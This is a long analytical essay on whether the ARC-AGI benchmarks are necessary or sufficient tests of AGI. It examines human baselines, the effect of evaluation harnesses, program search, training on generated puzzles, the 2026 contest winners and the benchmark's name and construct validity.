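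The makers' formula does not specify this false positive rate. Turing left a similar gap: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he never specified how much a given level of success should raise our confidence that a machine is intelligent. The rate is also hard to measure, because counting false positives requires another way to tell which of the systems that passed are AGIs. If no AGI exists yet, every system that has passed so far is a false positive, and since the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now close to the maximum, its false positive rate among today's leading models must be high.

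## Whether a general intelligence must pass

Human scores are a problem for the claim that any AGI must be able to solve the ARC puzzles. The makers judge AI against people because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the human mind is "our only existence proof of general intelligence". Yet the average person scores well below the 85% required for ARC Prize's grand prize on the grid puzzles. If people who score 60% are generally intelligent, then a score of 85% isn't necessary for general intelligence.

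The 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* says that "failure to solve it means a system isn't AGI", and also that typical people average 60%. The gap between 3% and 60% is a good reason to deny that o3 was an AGI, but it doesn't settle what to conclude about a system that also scores 60%.

The problem concerns general intelligence only, since usefulness plays no part in the makers' definition.

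### What people score

The original evidence that people can solve the puzzles was thin. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, run at New York University with 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most participants received five random tasks from either the public training set or the harder public evaluation set, and about ten people tried each evaluation task. They had no time limit and three attempts at each task, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. They were paid $10, with a possible $1 bonus.

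On the evaluation set, people solved an average of 64.2% of the tasks within three attempts, 60.2% within two, and 47.8% on the first. The Foundation now allows machines two attempts. About a quarter of the people in this part of the study quit early. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

About a third of participants (33.8%) solved every evaluation task they tried, and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each task, fewer than one person in a hundred would fail five in a row, so people must differ a great deal in ability or effort, although those who quit after a failure or two inflate the 16.7%. Probably only a minority would reach 85% on a full set of 100 tasks, but the study cannot show how many. With five tasks, reaching 85% means solving all five, and someone who solves 80% in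 the long run has a one in three chance of doing that.

For ARC-AGI-2 the Foundation did its own testing. It put 407 people in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for each task they solved. Several different averages from this study are in circulation:

| Average | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 62% | Every test grid that people tried, including many that the makers later dropped |
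| 66% | Apparently the test grids in the final version, including the easier training tasks |
| 75% | The final tasks again, averaged task by task |
| 60% | The semi-private tasks, according to the launch announcement |
| 53% or lower | The semi-private tasks, according to a critic's estimate |

The first three figures come from ARC Prize's technical report on the benchmark. The fourth, from ARC Prize (2025), is the one to compare with AI scores, because the Foundation scores commercial models on the semi-private tasks. The critic's estimate comes from a forum post. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* takes from a chart that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private task, and divides this by the nine or ten people who, according to the Foundation, tried each one. But the technical report counts 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about seven per grid, and 4.8 out of seven would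 be about two thirds. The published 60% lies between these estimates and is the best single figure.

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation had 486 members of the public play 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, though the Foundation's web post on the study counts 458 people. Sessions again lasted 90 minutes and covered about nine games. Players got one try at each game, and staff prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes.

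ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and finished 145 times (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35. Since the benchmark gives partial credit for levels completed, players who don't finish a game can still score above zero. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on these games.

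### What "humans solve 100%" means

The Foundation also states that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. Testers in the ARC-AGI-2 study tried about 33 test grids each on average, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* states that nobody is known to have scored 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks.

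The 100% figure also follows from how the tasks were chosen. ARC Prize kept a grid task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Games that didn't qualify went back to their developers.

Requiring only two people out of ten to finish a game is a low bar. If one person in ten can finish a game, a random group of ten will include at least two such people about 26% of the time, so about 26% of games that hard would qualify. The developers look for tasks that are easy for humans, but the selection rule only ensures that some humans can do them.

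The scoring exaggerates the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI, as the forum commenter momom2 argues in *momom2's Shortform*. momom2 calls the contrast "basically p-hacking" (searching data until something looks significant), which is too harsh because the Foundation publishes its scoring rule. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so anyone who got stuck is excluded. (The baseline was originally set by the second-best player, but the Foundation relaxed it because luck affected it too much.) Matching the baseline on every level earns 100%, a score the typical tester would not reach.

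None of this is a flaw if the purpose is to show that every task is within human ability. Even one solver per task would be enough for that. It becomes a problem when someone reads the 100% as an ordinary person's score.

### Whose ability counts

The makers define an AGI as able to acquire any skill that a human can, which on a strict reading includes skills that only some humans can acquire. No individual meets that standard, because nobody can learn everything that everybody else can. One possible reply is therefore that people who do badly at ARC are not counterexamples, because they aren't AGIs either. On this reading, "human" in the definition refers to humanity as a group, and the 100% figure is accurate for that group.

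This preserves the claim, but it makes AGI something more capable than any one of us, and a system that fails ARC could still be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person. It also fits badly with the makers' appeal to the human mind as proof that general intelligence exists, because humanity as a whole doesn't have a mind and the proof presumably lies in individual minds.

Perhaps nearly everyone could solve the puzzles given enough time and a reason to try. LeGris and colleagues distinguish competence, what people can do in principle, from performance, what they actually do when tested, and say their averages show what a paid internet worker will typically do at that rate of pay. Some evidence suggests that performance understates competence. In their study, a second attempt raised the success rate on evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%, so many first failures were slips or bad guesses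 that people could correct. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, people had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, which gave them an incentive to skip hard tasks. Many ARC-AGI-3 players also gave up quickly. Failed attempts of under 20 minutes had a median length of 4.7 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful attempts.

But lack of effort can't fully explain these results. The online workers spent about six and a half minutes on the evaluation tasks and four and a half on the training tasks, yet did worse on the evaluation tasks. ARC Prize wrote that highly intelligent people found more than 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks easy, which suggests that others did not. To find out how much motivation matters, someone would have to give ordinary people a whole test set, good pay and as many days as they wanted.

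The condition could instead apply to each task, with no overall threshold. At least two members of the public solved each task, so an AGI should be able to solve it too. This would require a score of 100%, which is stricter than the prize and too strict, because some tasks are ambiguous. ARC Prize allows two guesses partly for that reason, but if a few tasks have three equally good answers, even an ideal solver will sometimes miss. Failing one task is also weak evidence that a system lacks a skill. The condition makes more sense for kinds of task. For example, if ordinary people often solve puzzles in which one rule depends on another and a system never does, it lacks a skill that humans have.

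The human data best support a comparative version of the claim, that a system is not an AGI if it scores far below ordinary people under conditions that are fair to it. By this standard, the models of early 2025 were not AGIs, because they scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. A system that scored 70% could still be one, although its score would be too low to win the grand prize.

Even the comparative version would exclude some of the people who solved none of their five puzzles. But these people have learned a language and probably a trade, and they find their way around new places and new people, so we rightly treat their failure at the puzzles as weaker evidence. A language model's other successes are harder to weigh against a failure at the puzzles because, as Chollet argued about chess programs, they may come from training data rather than an ability to learn.

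### Blindness and the form of the puzzles

A person blind from birth can't solve a puzzle shown on a screen, but nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. If solving ARC-AGI meant solving coloured grids by sight, it would not be necessary for general intelligence.

ARC Prize could reasonably reply that an AGI would only have to solve the puzzles in a form it can perceive. It describes the tasks as grids of discrete symbols that are merely displayed as coloured cells. The puzzle is the arrangement and the rule, so a blind person could receive it as raised tiles of different textures.

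With that qualification, the form of the puzzles matters for machines too. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers. A sighted person who had to work from the numbers would find many of the puzzles much harder, because symmetry and enclosure are obvious in a picture and hard to spot in a list. The games are worse, since every screen has 64 rows of 64 cells, or 4,096 numbers. A model's failure could come partly from difficulty recovering shapes from text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the distinction between competence and performance to AI for this kind of reason. It compares three reasoning models with people on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, with the tasks given both as text and as images, and with and without programming tools. It criticizes most AI studies for assuming that accuracy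 is a good guide to competence.

The Foundation maintains that neither perception nor the text format limits leading models on ARC-AGI-3. It cites an experiment in which a model succeeded at a game in the same format once it had better software around it.

### When the set-up causes the failure

That experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all the public games. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model write and run Python code to search its record of earlier screens, so that it did not have to keep every 4,096-cell grid in view. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's, while on BP35 it scored 0.0% both ways.

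The makers concluded that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because success on some games doesn't carry over to others. The TR87 result is more troubling for the necessity claim. Anyone who saw only the first score would have said that the model could not work out the game, yet the same model nearly matched the human baseline with no further training. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had seen, so the harness helped with at least one unfamiliar game. The result doesn't quite prove the Foundation's point about perception, though, because a model that can run code on a grid can get around any difficulty it has in reading the grid.

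BP35 gives better evidence of a missing ability. It was one of the hardest games for people, but ten of the 14 players completed at least six of its nine levels. A model that makes no progress, with or without help, fails in a different way from a person who gets stuck near the end.

In the Duke harness, human engineers supplied a method for handling the games, so one can argue that some of the intelligence was theirs. That argument is much weaker against an experiment OpenAI published in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%. This puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's staff read the Foundation's analysis of how an earlier OpenAI model had failed, then looked at what the official harness did between moves.

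They found that after every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the long working-out that precedes an answer. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again each turn. They also found that once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, including the model's early moves.

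OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long, where the official harness would cut it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The settings add no information about the games and only let the model keep what it had worked out. Much of the original failure therefore happened because the software discarded the model's earlier work.

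Forgetting did not explain all of the model's shortfall, since its score of 38.3% was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. The test's makers can also point out that the forgetting was partly avoidable. The Foundation's instructions told every model that its entire reply would be carried over to the next turn, so a resourceful model could have written down what it needed. OpenAI replies that its models are trained to think in private messages that stay available, and that the test removed something they normally rely on.

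Very low scores on the games should also be read with caution, because the Foundation squares a system's efficiency on each level. Taking twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, taking five times as many earns 4%, and beyond that the Foundation stops the attempt. A score near zero therefore doesn't distinguish a system that would have succeeded slowly from one that would never have succeeded. Neither is an AGI by the makers' definition, which requires learning as efficiently as people do, but only the second lacks the ability altogether.

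### What the Standard harness adds to the claim

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, but he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

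The ARC Prize Foundation nevertheless kept a version of the stricter condition. It wrote in September 2026 that "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3" with the Standard harness, where a model's memory depends on the notes it keeps.

This claim is stronger than the original, which required only that an AGI be able to solve the puzzles. Now it must be able to solve them while losing its private reasoning between moves, except for what it wrote down. The makers' definition doesn't imply the added condition. It compares a system with what humans can do, and the people who set the baseline had no notepad but kept their memories throughout. The fair human comparison would be someone who forgot every thought after each move and had to rely on notes. People with severe amnesia live somewhat like this. We wouldn't expect them to finish a long puzzle game in as few moves as everyone else,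 and we wouldn't say they lacked general intelligence if they took more.

The makers' original reason for testing without harnesses was that an AGI wouldn't need task-specific help. That is a good reason to set aside the Duke harness, but it doesn't apply to a memory that a model uses for every task, which is closer to part of the system than to outside help.

The stronger claim may still be true. A very capable system might take such good notes that losing everything else hardly mattered, and the ability to work within a strange and inconvenient interface is arguably part of general intelligence. But the stronger claim needs a separate argument, and the choice between the two conditions can change the verdict on a system. GPT-6 Astra fails the stronger condition, with a score of 62.7% using the Standard harness, but nearly meets the weaker one, with 99.9% using its developer's memory features.

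## Why passing is not enough

A system that passes ARC-AGI may still fail to be AGI, for two reasons. First, ARC-AGI, like every benchmark, is finite and covers only a small part of what people can learn, so a system could master its puzzles and still be unable to learn something else. Second, a particular version may have flaws, such as puzzles that a program can solve by trial and error. The makers can fix these flaws in a new version, but the first problem would remain.

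### What the puzzles leave out

ARC-AGI tasks take people far less time than learning a trade does. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on an average task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second, and the games in the third are designed to take at most 20 minutes. A nurse or a carpenter learns for years, building each year on what they learned before. A system that forgot everything after each task or game could get full marks on all three versions, but it could hardly learn a trade.

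The makers could write longer tests, but their own rules limit what those tests could contain. The rules exclude language and culture so that people and machines start on equal terms, but most adult skills depend on such knowledge. Drafting a contract, for example, takes a language and some law, so a test of it would give up that equality. The games also change only when the player makes a move, so they don't test any skill that depends on reacting in time.

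All this matters more because a machine that can solve the puzzles can't necessarily do most other things. The best evidence for this is the programs that people have built for ARC.

### Program search and pooled entries

The first big contest on the puzzles, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks using what *ARC-AGI-3* describes as brute-force program search. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%.

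Program search starts with a library of simple, handwritten grid operations, such as rotating a shape or cropping the grid to it. For each puzzle, the program tries as many chains of these operations as time allows. It keeps any chain that turns every demonstration input into the right output, then runs it on the test input. A library of 100 operations gives a million chains of three, which a computer can get through quickly, and ten billion chains of five, which are much harder to get through. In Chollet's terms, the library is a strong prior. A person had already worked out which operations would be useful, and the computer mostly just tried combinations of them quickly.

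A score of 20% is far from a pass, but it showed that the method behind it was enough to solve some of the puzzles. Progress was slow for years afterwards. ARC Prize reports that the best scores were around 34% until early 2024, and that the top score during that year's contest was 55.5%. In December 2024 Chollet reported that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries scored 81% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, close to the 85% target. The ensemble presumably did so much better than the best single entry because different entries solved different puzzles. Combining puzzle solvers doesn't enable them to do anything except solve puzzles, so if the ensemble had reached 85%, it would have been a clear false positive.

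This flaw doesn't seem inherent to ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI-2 removed much of it. A team called the ARChitects scored 53.5% on the first version in 2024. The following year, according to Chollet and colleagues, the team scored 16.53% on the second version with a substantially improved system.

Search still solves some of the newer puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for the rule that most compactly describes a puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per task.

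### Training on generated puzzles

A more serious flaw affects modern language models. Each hidden puzzle is supposed to have a rule that the system has never met, so that it has to work the rule out on the spot. A developer can undermine this without ever seeing a hidden puzzle, by repeating four steps:

1. A model or a program invents a new puzzle in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve it and writes out its reasoning.
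3. A checker compares the answer with the correct grid and throws away the failures.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and the improved model goes back to the first step.

The third step is easy for ARC because every cell of an answer is either right or wrong. A program that generates a puzzle can also compute the correct answer, so no person has to check attempts by hand. *ARC-AGI-3* says that such a loop can run to millions of tasks.

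A made-up example shows how a large volume of practice puzzles can replace adaptation. If every rule in a test is a chain of up to three operations from a list of 50, there are 127,550 possible rules. A developer who generates 2.3 million puzzles will cover each rule about 18 times on average, so for nearly any hidden puzzle, the model has already been trained on the same rule with other grids. It then only has to recognise which rule applies. If the rules are chains of five operations, there are more than 300 million, and the same 2.3 million puzzles cover less than 1% of them. Longer chains therefore make a benchmark harder to pass this way, until developers generate enough puzzles to cover them.

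The figure of 2.3 million is realistic. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), a paper by contest entrants, describes generating more synthetic tasks than that to train a model with about 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small for a language model.

A system that learned the rules in training would rate lower on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence than one that worked them out during the test, even if both got the same score. Rules learned in training count as priors, and they also lower the generalization difficulty of the tasks. The benchmark doesn't show this difference because it reports only the share of tasks solved.

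Generated puzzles help only if they resemble the hidden ones, which is hard to achieve. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) built a corpus of 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, which they took great care to make distinct, and used it to train a model that outputs answer grids directly. Further training on 1,920 real tasks raised the model's average score on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 from 28.96% to 31.72%. A version trained on both the real tasks and the whole corpus scored 28.61%.

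One likely reason is that the generated puzzles looked different from those in the public evaluation set. The output grid had the same shape as the input in about 10% of the generated pairs, compared with about 70% in the evaluation set. The model had also already been trained on another team's synthetic puzzles, so the experiment shows only that adding more may not help.

### What Gemini 3 gave away

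The makers believe that frontier models have benefited from this kind of training, and their published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation gave the model the grids as arrays of whole numbers, with a prompt that didn't mention ARC-AGI or say that the numbers stood for colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's own displays use for those numbers.

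This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, because an array of numbers gives no reason to think of colours, let alone the right ones. It is much weaker evidence of the four-step loop. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with plenty of code for displaying them, and a model could have learned the colours from that code. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help find the rule of a new puzzle.

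ARC Prize (2025), the benchmark's maker, acknowledged in its analysis of that year's contest that the public and hidden tasks may be so similar that a model trained on enough public material can overfit to both. It could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose, and it was "not precisely sure how much" the overfitting had helped.

### The winners of 2026

The strongest evidence that passing ARC doesn't establish AGI would be a system that passes because it was built for ARC puzzles and can do little else. The contest results of 4 December 2026 may include one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Chen's score is equivalent to solving 109.5 of the 120 tasks, since puzzles with several test grids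 can earn partial credit. Three other teams also scored above 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

Neither report explains how the system works or what else it can do, but the contest rules narrow the possibilities. According to ARC Prize, entries run without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude, and entrants must publish their code to be eligible for a prize. Entries run on four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each and have twelve hours for all 240 hidden tasks.

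An offline system need not be narrow, however, because companies release general-purpose models that anyone can download, and some fit on this hardware. One of the two that Nguyen and Trinh entered was Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model that can write tens of thousands of words of working before it answers. On the contest machine it could produce about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) for each test grid, enough for one long attempt at every grid but not for two. It scored 44.03%. Most of the improvement over their first attempt, which scored 26.81%, came from managing time better and from having the model write a program to check its answer against the demonstrations. The Foundation had measured about 42% for the same model without their training and with no time limit.

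Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few at a time. To free memory, they cut the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 296, based partly on which ones the model used on ARC tasks. This probably weakened any other abilities that relied on the removed experts, so the system is somewhere between a general model and a puzzle specialist.

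Wherever Chen's system lies on that range, it is a counterexample to sufficiency as long as it isn't an AGI, and the makers' other benchmark gives a reason to think it isn't. Fields Model also entered the ARC-AGI-3 contest and came second to Tufa Labs, which scored 72.56% against a human baseline of 100%. If an AGI must match that baseline, as the makers hold, no team in either contest has shown that it has one. Chen may have entered different programs in the two contests, or the hardware may have held back the second one. But it would be very odd to have a general intelligence that fits on four modest processors and enter something worse for a $700,000 prize.

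A new version can therefore help identify false positives of an old one, but only those that lack an ability the new version tests. A system that passed both could still be a false positive for some other reason.

### Small models trained from scratch

The clearest examples of narrow solvers are small networks that start with random parameters and learn only from grid puzzles, so they can't hold a conversation or write a program.

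CompressARC, the smallest well-known ARC solver, has 76,000 parameters, while a typical language model has billions. Chollet and colleagues explain that a fresh copy trains on each puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the demonstrations, and that this description also gives the answer for the test grid. The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million parameters and revises its answer up to 16 times. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained in an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

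| System | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | the puzzle at hand | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| A network of 76 million parameters, reported by Faisal | trained from scratch | | 35.69% |
| Nguyen and Trinh's larger model | general training, then cut down | | 56.67% |
| Chen's system | not reported | | 91.25% |

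The scores come from different sets of tasks, so only large differences between them are informative. Networks that can only solve grid puzzles scored about 45% on the first version, while people given two attempts averaged 60.2% in the study by LeGris and colleagues. The same networks scored below 10% on the second version, but by late 2026 another network trained from scratch had reached 35.69%, well above the previous year's winning score.

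None of these networks has come near 85%. No purely narrow solver is known to have passed ARC-AGI-2, though Chen's system or one of the other three winners could turn out to be one. Scores have risen so fast that a narrow solver seems likely to pass eventually. But the proof that ARC-AGI-2 is insufficient doesn't depend on that, because a general-purpose model that passes and still falls short of AGI is just as good a counterexample.

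### Whether a pass still shows fluid intelligence

ARC-AGI's makers also hold that passing shows some fluid intelligence, and CompressARC suggests that this can be true even of a narrow solver. It starts each puzzle with no experience of any other, so when it gets one right, it has worked out the rule from a few demonstrations. Its designer did build some assumptions about grids into the network, and these count as priors. Even so, although CompressARC can learn only within one tiny domain, what it does there is fairly close to what Chollet meant by acquiring a skill efficiently.

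Training on generated puzzles is the main threat to the claim. If a system has practised nearly every rule in the test, it can pass by recognising them, and its score mainly reflects the developer's preparation. Two systems could both score 91.25%, one by learning from the demonstrations and the other by recall, and only the first result would be evidence of fluid intelligence.

ARC Prize answered in 2025, writing about commercial models, that this kind of overfitting itself takes some fluid intelligence. A model that could only repeat its training data would fail on hidden puzzles, however many similar ones it had seen. ARC Prize therefore says that reasoning models have "demonstrated non-zero fluid intelligence", and that the new shortcut is possible because these models can adapt to tasks further from their training.

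That is a reasonable reply when the practice puzzles are only loosely similar to the hidden ones. It gets weaker as the practice puzzles cover more of what the hidden ones test. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that enough generated tasks could reduce or remove the need to adapt at test time. A pass under those conditions would not show fluid intelligence, so the makers can't rest the claim on the score alone and also need evidence that the system was still adapting.

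Faisal reports that all the 2026 winning solutions are open source and run offline, so anyone with the right hardware can look for that evidence in them. Many contest systems, including Jack Cole's in 2024, retrain on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering. A researcher could switch off this retraining and see how far the score falls. A large drop would mean that the system learns something from each puzzle, but a small drop would be harder to interpret, since a reasoning model can also adapt while it writes out its working.

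A researcher could also test the winning programs on something other than ARC puzzles, as Chollet proposed in 2019. Case and Danger did this with AlexNot, which they credit with "non-trivial fluid intelligence". They made a version that recovers known differential equations, which describe how quantities change, from sparse and noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. The method evidently has uses beyond ARC. But Case and Danger had to adapt the program themselves, and under the definition used by ARC's makers, an AGI would have to do that on its own.

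A year before Chen's win, ARC Prize had already lowered its expectations of what a winning entry would show. It wrote in December 2025 that engineering was now the main obstacle to a prize-winning score on the grid puzzles, while matching human efficiency still required new scientific ideas. Chollet had expected a winning solution to be a huge milestone, but by the time Chen produced one, ARC Prize had also concluded that hidden tasks can test generalization only if they differ in kind from the public examples.

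## Whether a benchmark named for AGI can deny that passing it means AGI

The puzzles that Chen's system solved were originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the name Chollet gave them in 2019. Someone who sees the current name, ARC-AGI, could reasonably expect a pass to mean AGI, but the makers deny this. Whether their denial is fair depends partly on how the name came about and how they have used it.

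### How ARC became ARC-AGI

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* that they renamed the benchmark "to avoid name collisions with other AI benchmarks". The obvious collision was with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI that is also called ARC. In 2024 AI companies were announcing scores above 95% on the science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 5% on the grid puzzles. A reader who confused the two would have thought the puzzles were nearly solved.

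The new name, ARC-AGI, seems to have come into use around the time the makers began promoting their prize. Kamradt recalls Knoop already calling the benchmark that in early 2024, and Sequoia Capital used the name in its essay about the prize that summer.

The makers wanted a new name to avoid a name clash, but "ARC-Grids" would have worked just as well. They probably chose "AGI" because it was the subject they cared about. In 2019, before the name changed, Chollet had already described ARC as an attempt at "a human-like general intelligence benchmark". But he had designed the puzzles to measure broad generalization, so by his own scheme "AGI" refers to the wrong level of generalization.

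ARC Prize now uses the later name for the benchmark's whole history, stating on its website that Chollet introduced the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence" in 2019. Jones (2025), reporting on o3 for *Nature*, gave the same account. The error is small, but it makes the AGI label look like part of the original scientific proposal.

The makers also used the label to attract entrants, money and attention. ARC Prize's page on the first version calls it an "AGI yardstick" and says it was motivated by the need for "a true measure of AGI". In January 2025, as the makers were turning their self-funded competition into a foundation, ARC Prize (2025) presented the foundation as "a North Star for AGI". It wanted ARC-AGI to become a standard in research, policy and industry for "measuring and guiding AGI". On the donation page *ARC Prize Foundation*, one donor praises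 the Foundation for the most accurate and meaningful benchmark of progress toward AGI and even artificial superintelligence (ASI). ARC Prize later announced that five AI companies were sponsoring the third version and that an academic panel would audit its testing.

None of this shows that the makers chose the name to raise money, and they paid for the first year themselves, which suggests they didn't. But the foundation depends on donors and sponsors, so it now has a reason to keep a name that ties its puzzles to the AI industry's most famous goal.

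### The case against the name

People normally assume that a test's name describes what passing it shows. Someone who passes a driving test, for example, can drive. A test-maker who means something else has to keep explaining what a pass means, usually to people who have heard only the name and the score.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do, rather than what they did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him as saying that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, starting with himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

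Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the warning to benchmarks. Her examples include the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). When programs beat the human scores on benchmarks like these, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than people at reading, which she found unsurprising given the names. The benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and programs could score well on many of them by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

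Under McDermott's remedy, ARC-AGI might have been called Grid Puzzle Set 1. An OpenAI model's score of 87.5% would still have impressed people who knew how badly earlier models had done, but hardly anyone would have asked whether AGI had arrived. Since the evidence is the same under either name, any extra temptation to say "AGI" comes from the label or from what the makers have said about it. The original name, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, has some of the same problem, because it also names abilities that Chollet hoped to test. Mitchell's post on o3's result, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, uses that older name and describes the puzzles as "concept-induction tasks", which is closer to what a solver does.

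McDermott allowed that a name could turn out to be justified, since he held researchers guilty only "until proven innocent". The makers could therefore defend theirs by showing that the puzzles measure general intelligence. But Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can measure any general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He walks through rooms for carrots and for things found on a wall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. A benchmark is likewise a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, so a high score on it can't stand for ability in general.

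Raji and her colleagues were writing about GLUE and about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They set AGI aside, so using their argument against ARC-AGI extends it. One of their main complaints also doesn't apply to ARC-AGI. They expected anyone building a serious test of general ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, but found that GLUE's creators had picked from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly according to licensing and file formats. Chollet started from a definition of intelligence and a theory of what infants know. That is a much better basis for a test, though he acknowledged that the tasks he then wrote might overlap in concept and be less diverse than he wanted.

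The objection about finiteness still applies. Raji and colleagues also argue that adding more tasks cannot fix a benchmark's incompleteness, and a critic could say the same of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI's makers would probably answer that they never meant to test everything. They were looking for one ability on which all the others depend, and one kind of task may be enough to test for it. This is a good answer to the charge of incompleteness, but it works only if the puzzles isolate that ability.

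Some critics doubt that any benchmark score could show general intelligence. In *Arc Prize for AGI*, an online discussion that Park (2024) started the day after the prize's launch, the computer scientist John Sowa called the prize a "phony competition". He argued that nobody knows how to measure and compare intelligence, so such contests measure only the ability to take artificial tests. If he is right, the benchmark's name is indefensible, but so are all IQ tests and the claim that failing the benchmark rules out AGI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower and more convincing objection. A benchmark measures whether a system can produce correct answers, but we want to know whether it used general intelligence to produce them.

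### Construct validity

Construct validity, a concept from psychology, would settle the matter. Psychologists can't observe personality or intelligence directly, so they have to show that a test score is good evidence of the thing they want to measure, which they call the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity for benchmarks as the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. The study had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks' papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a definition that other researchers dispute.

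The makers of ARC-AGI have done better than many others by giving it a precise definition. Its content validity, or whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct, depends heavily on which construct one means. Short, unfamiliar puzzles are a reasonable sample of fluid intelligence, although even that is disputed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls ARC elegant and influential, but questions whether it measures fluid intelligence in general and cites Chollet's 2019 paper against the claim. The puzzles are a poor sample of AGI as the makers define it, because they leave out much of what people can learn.

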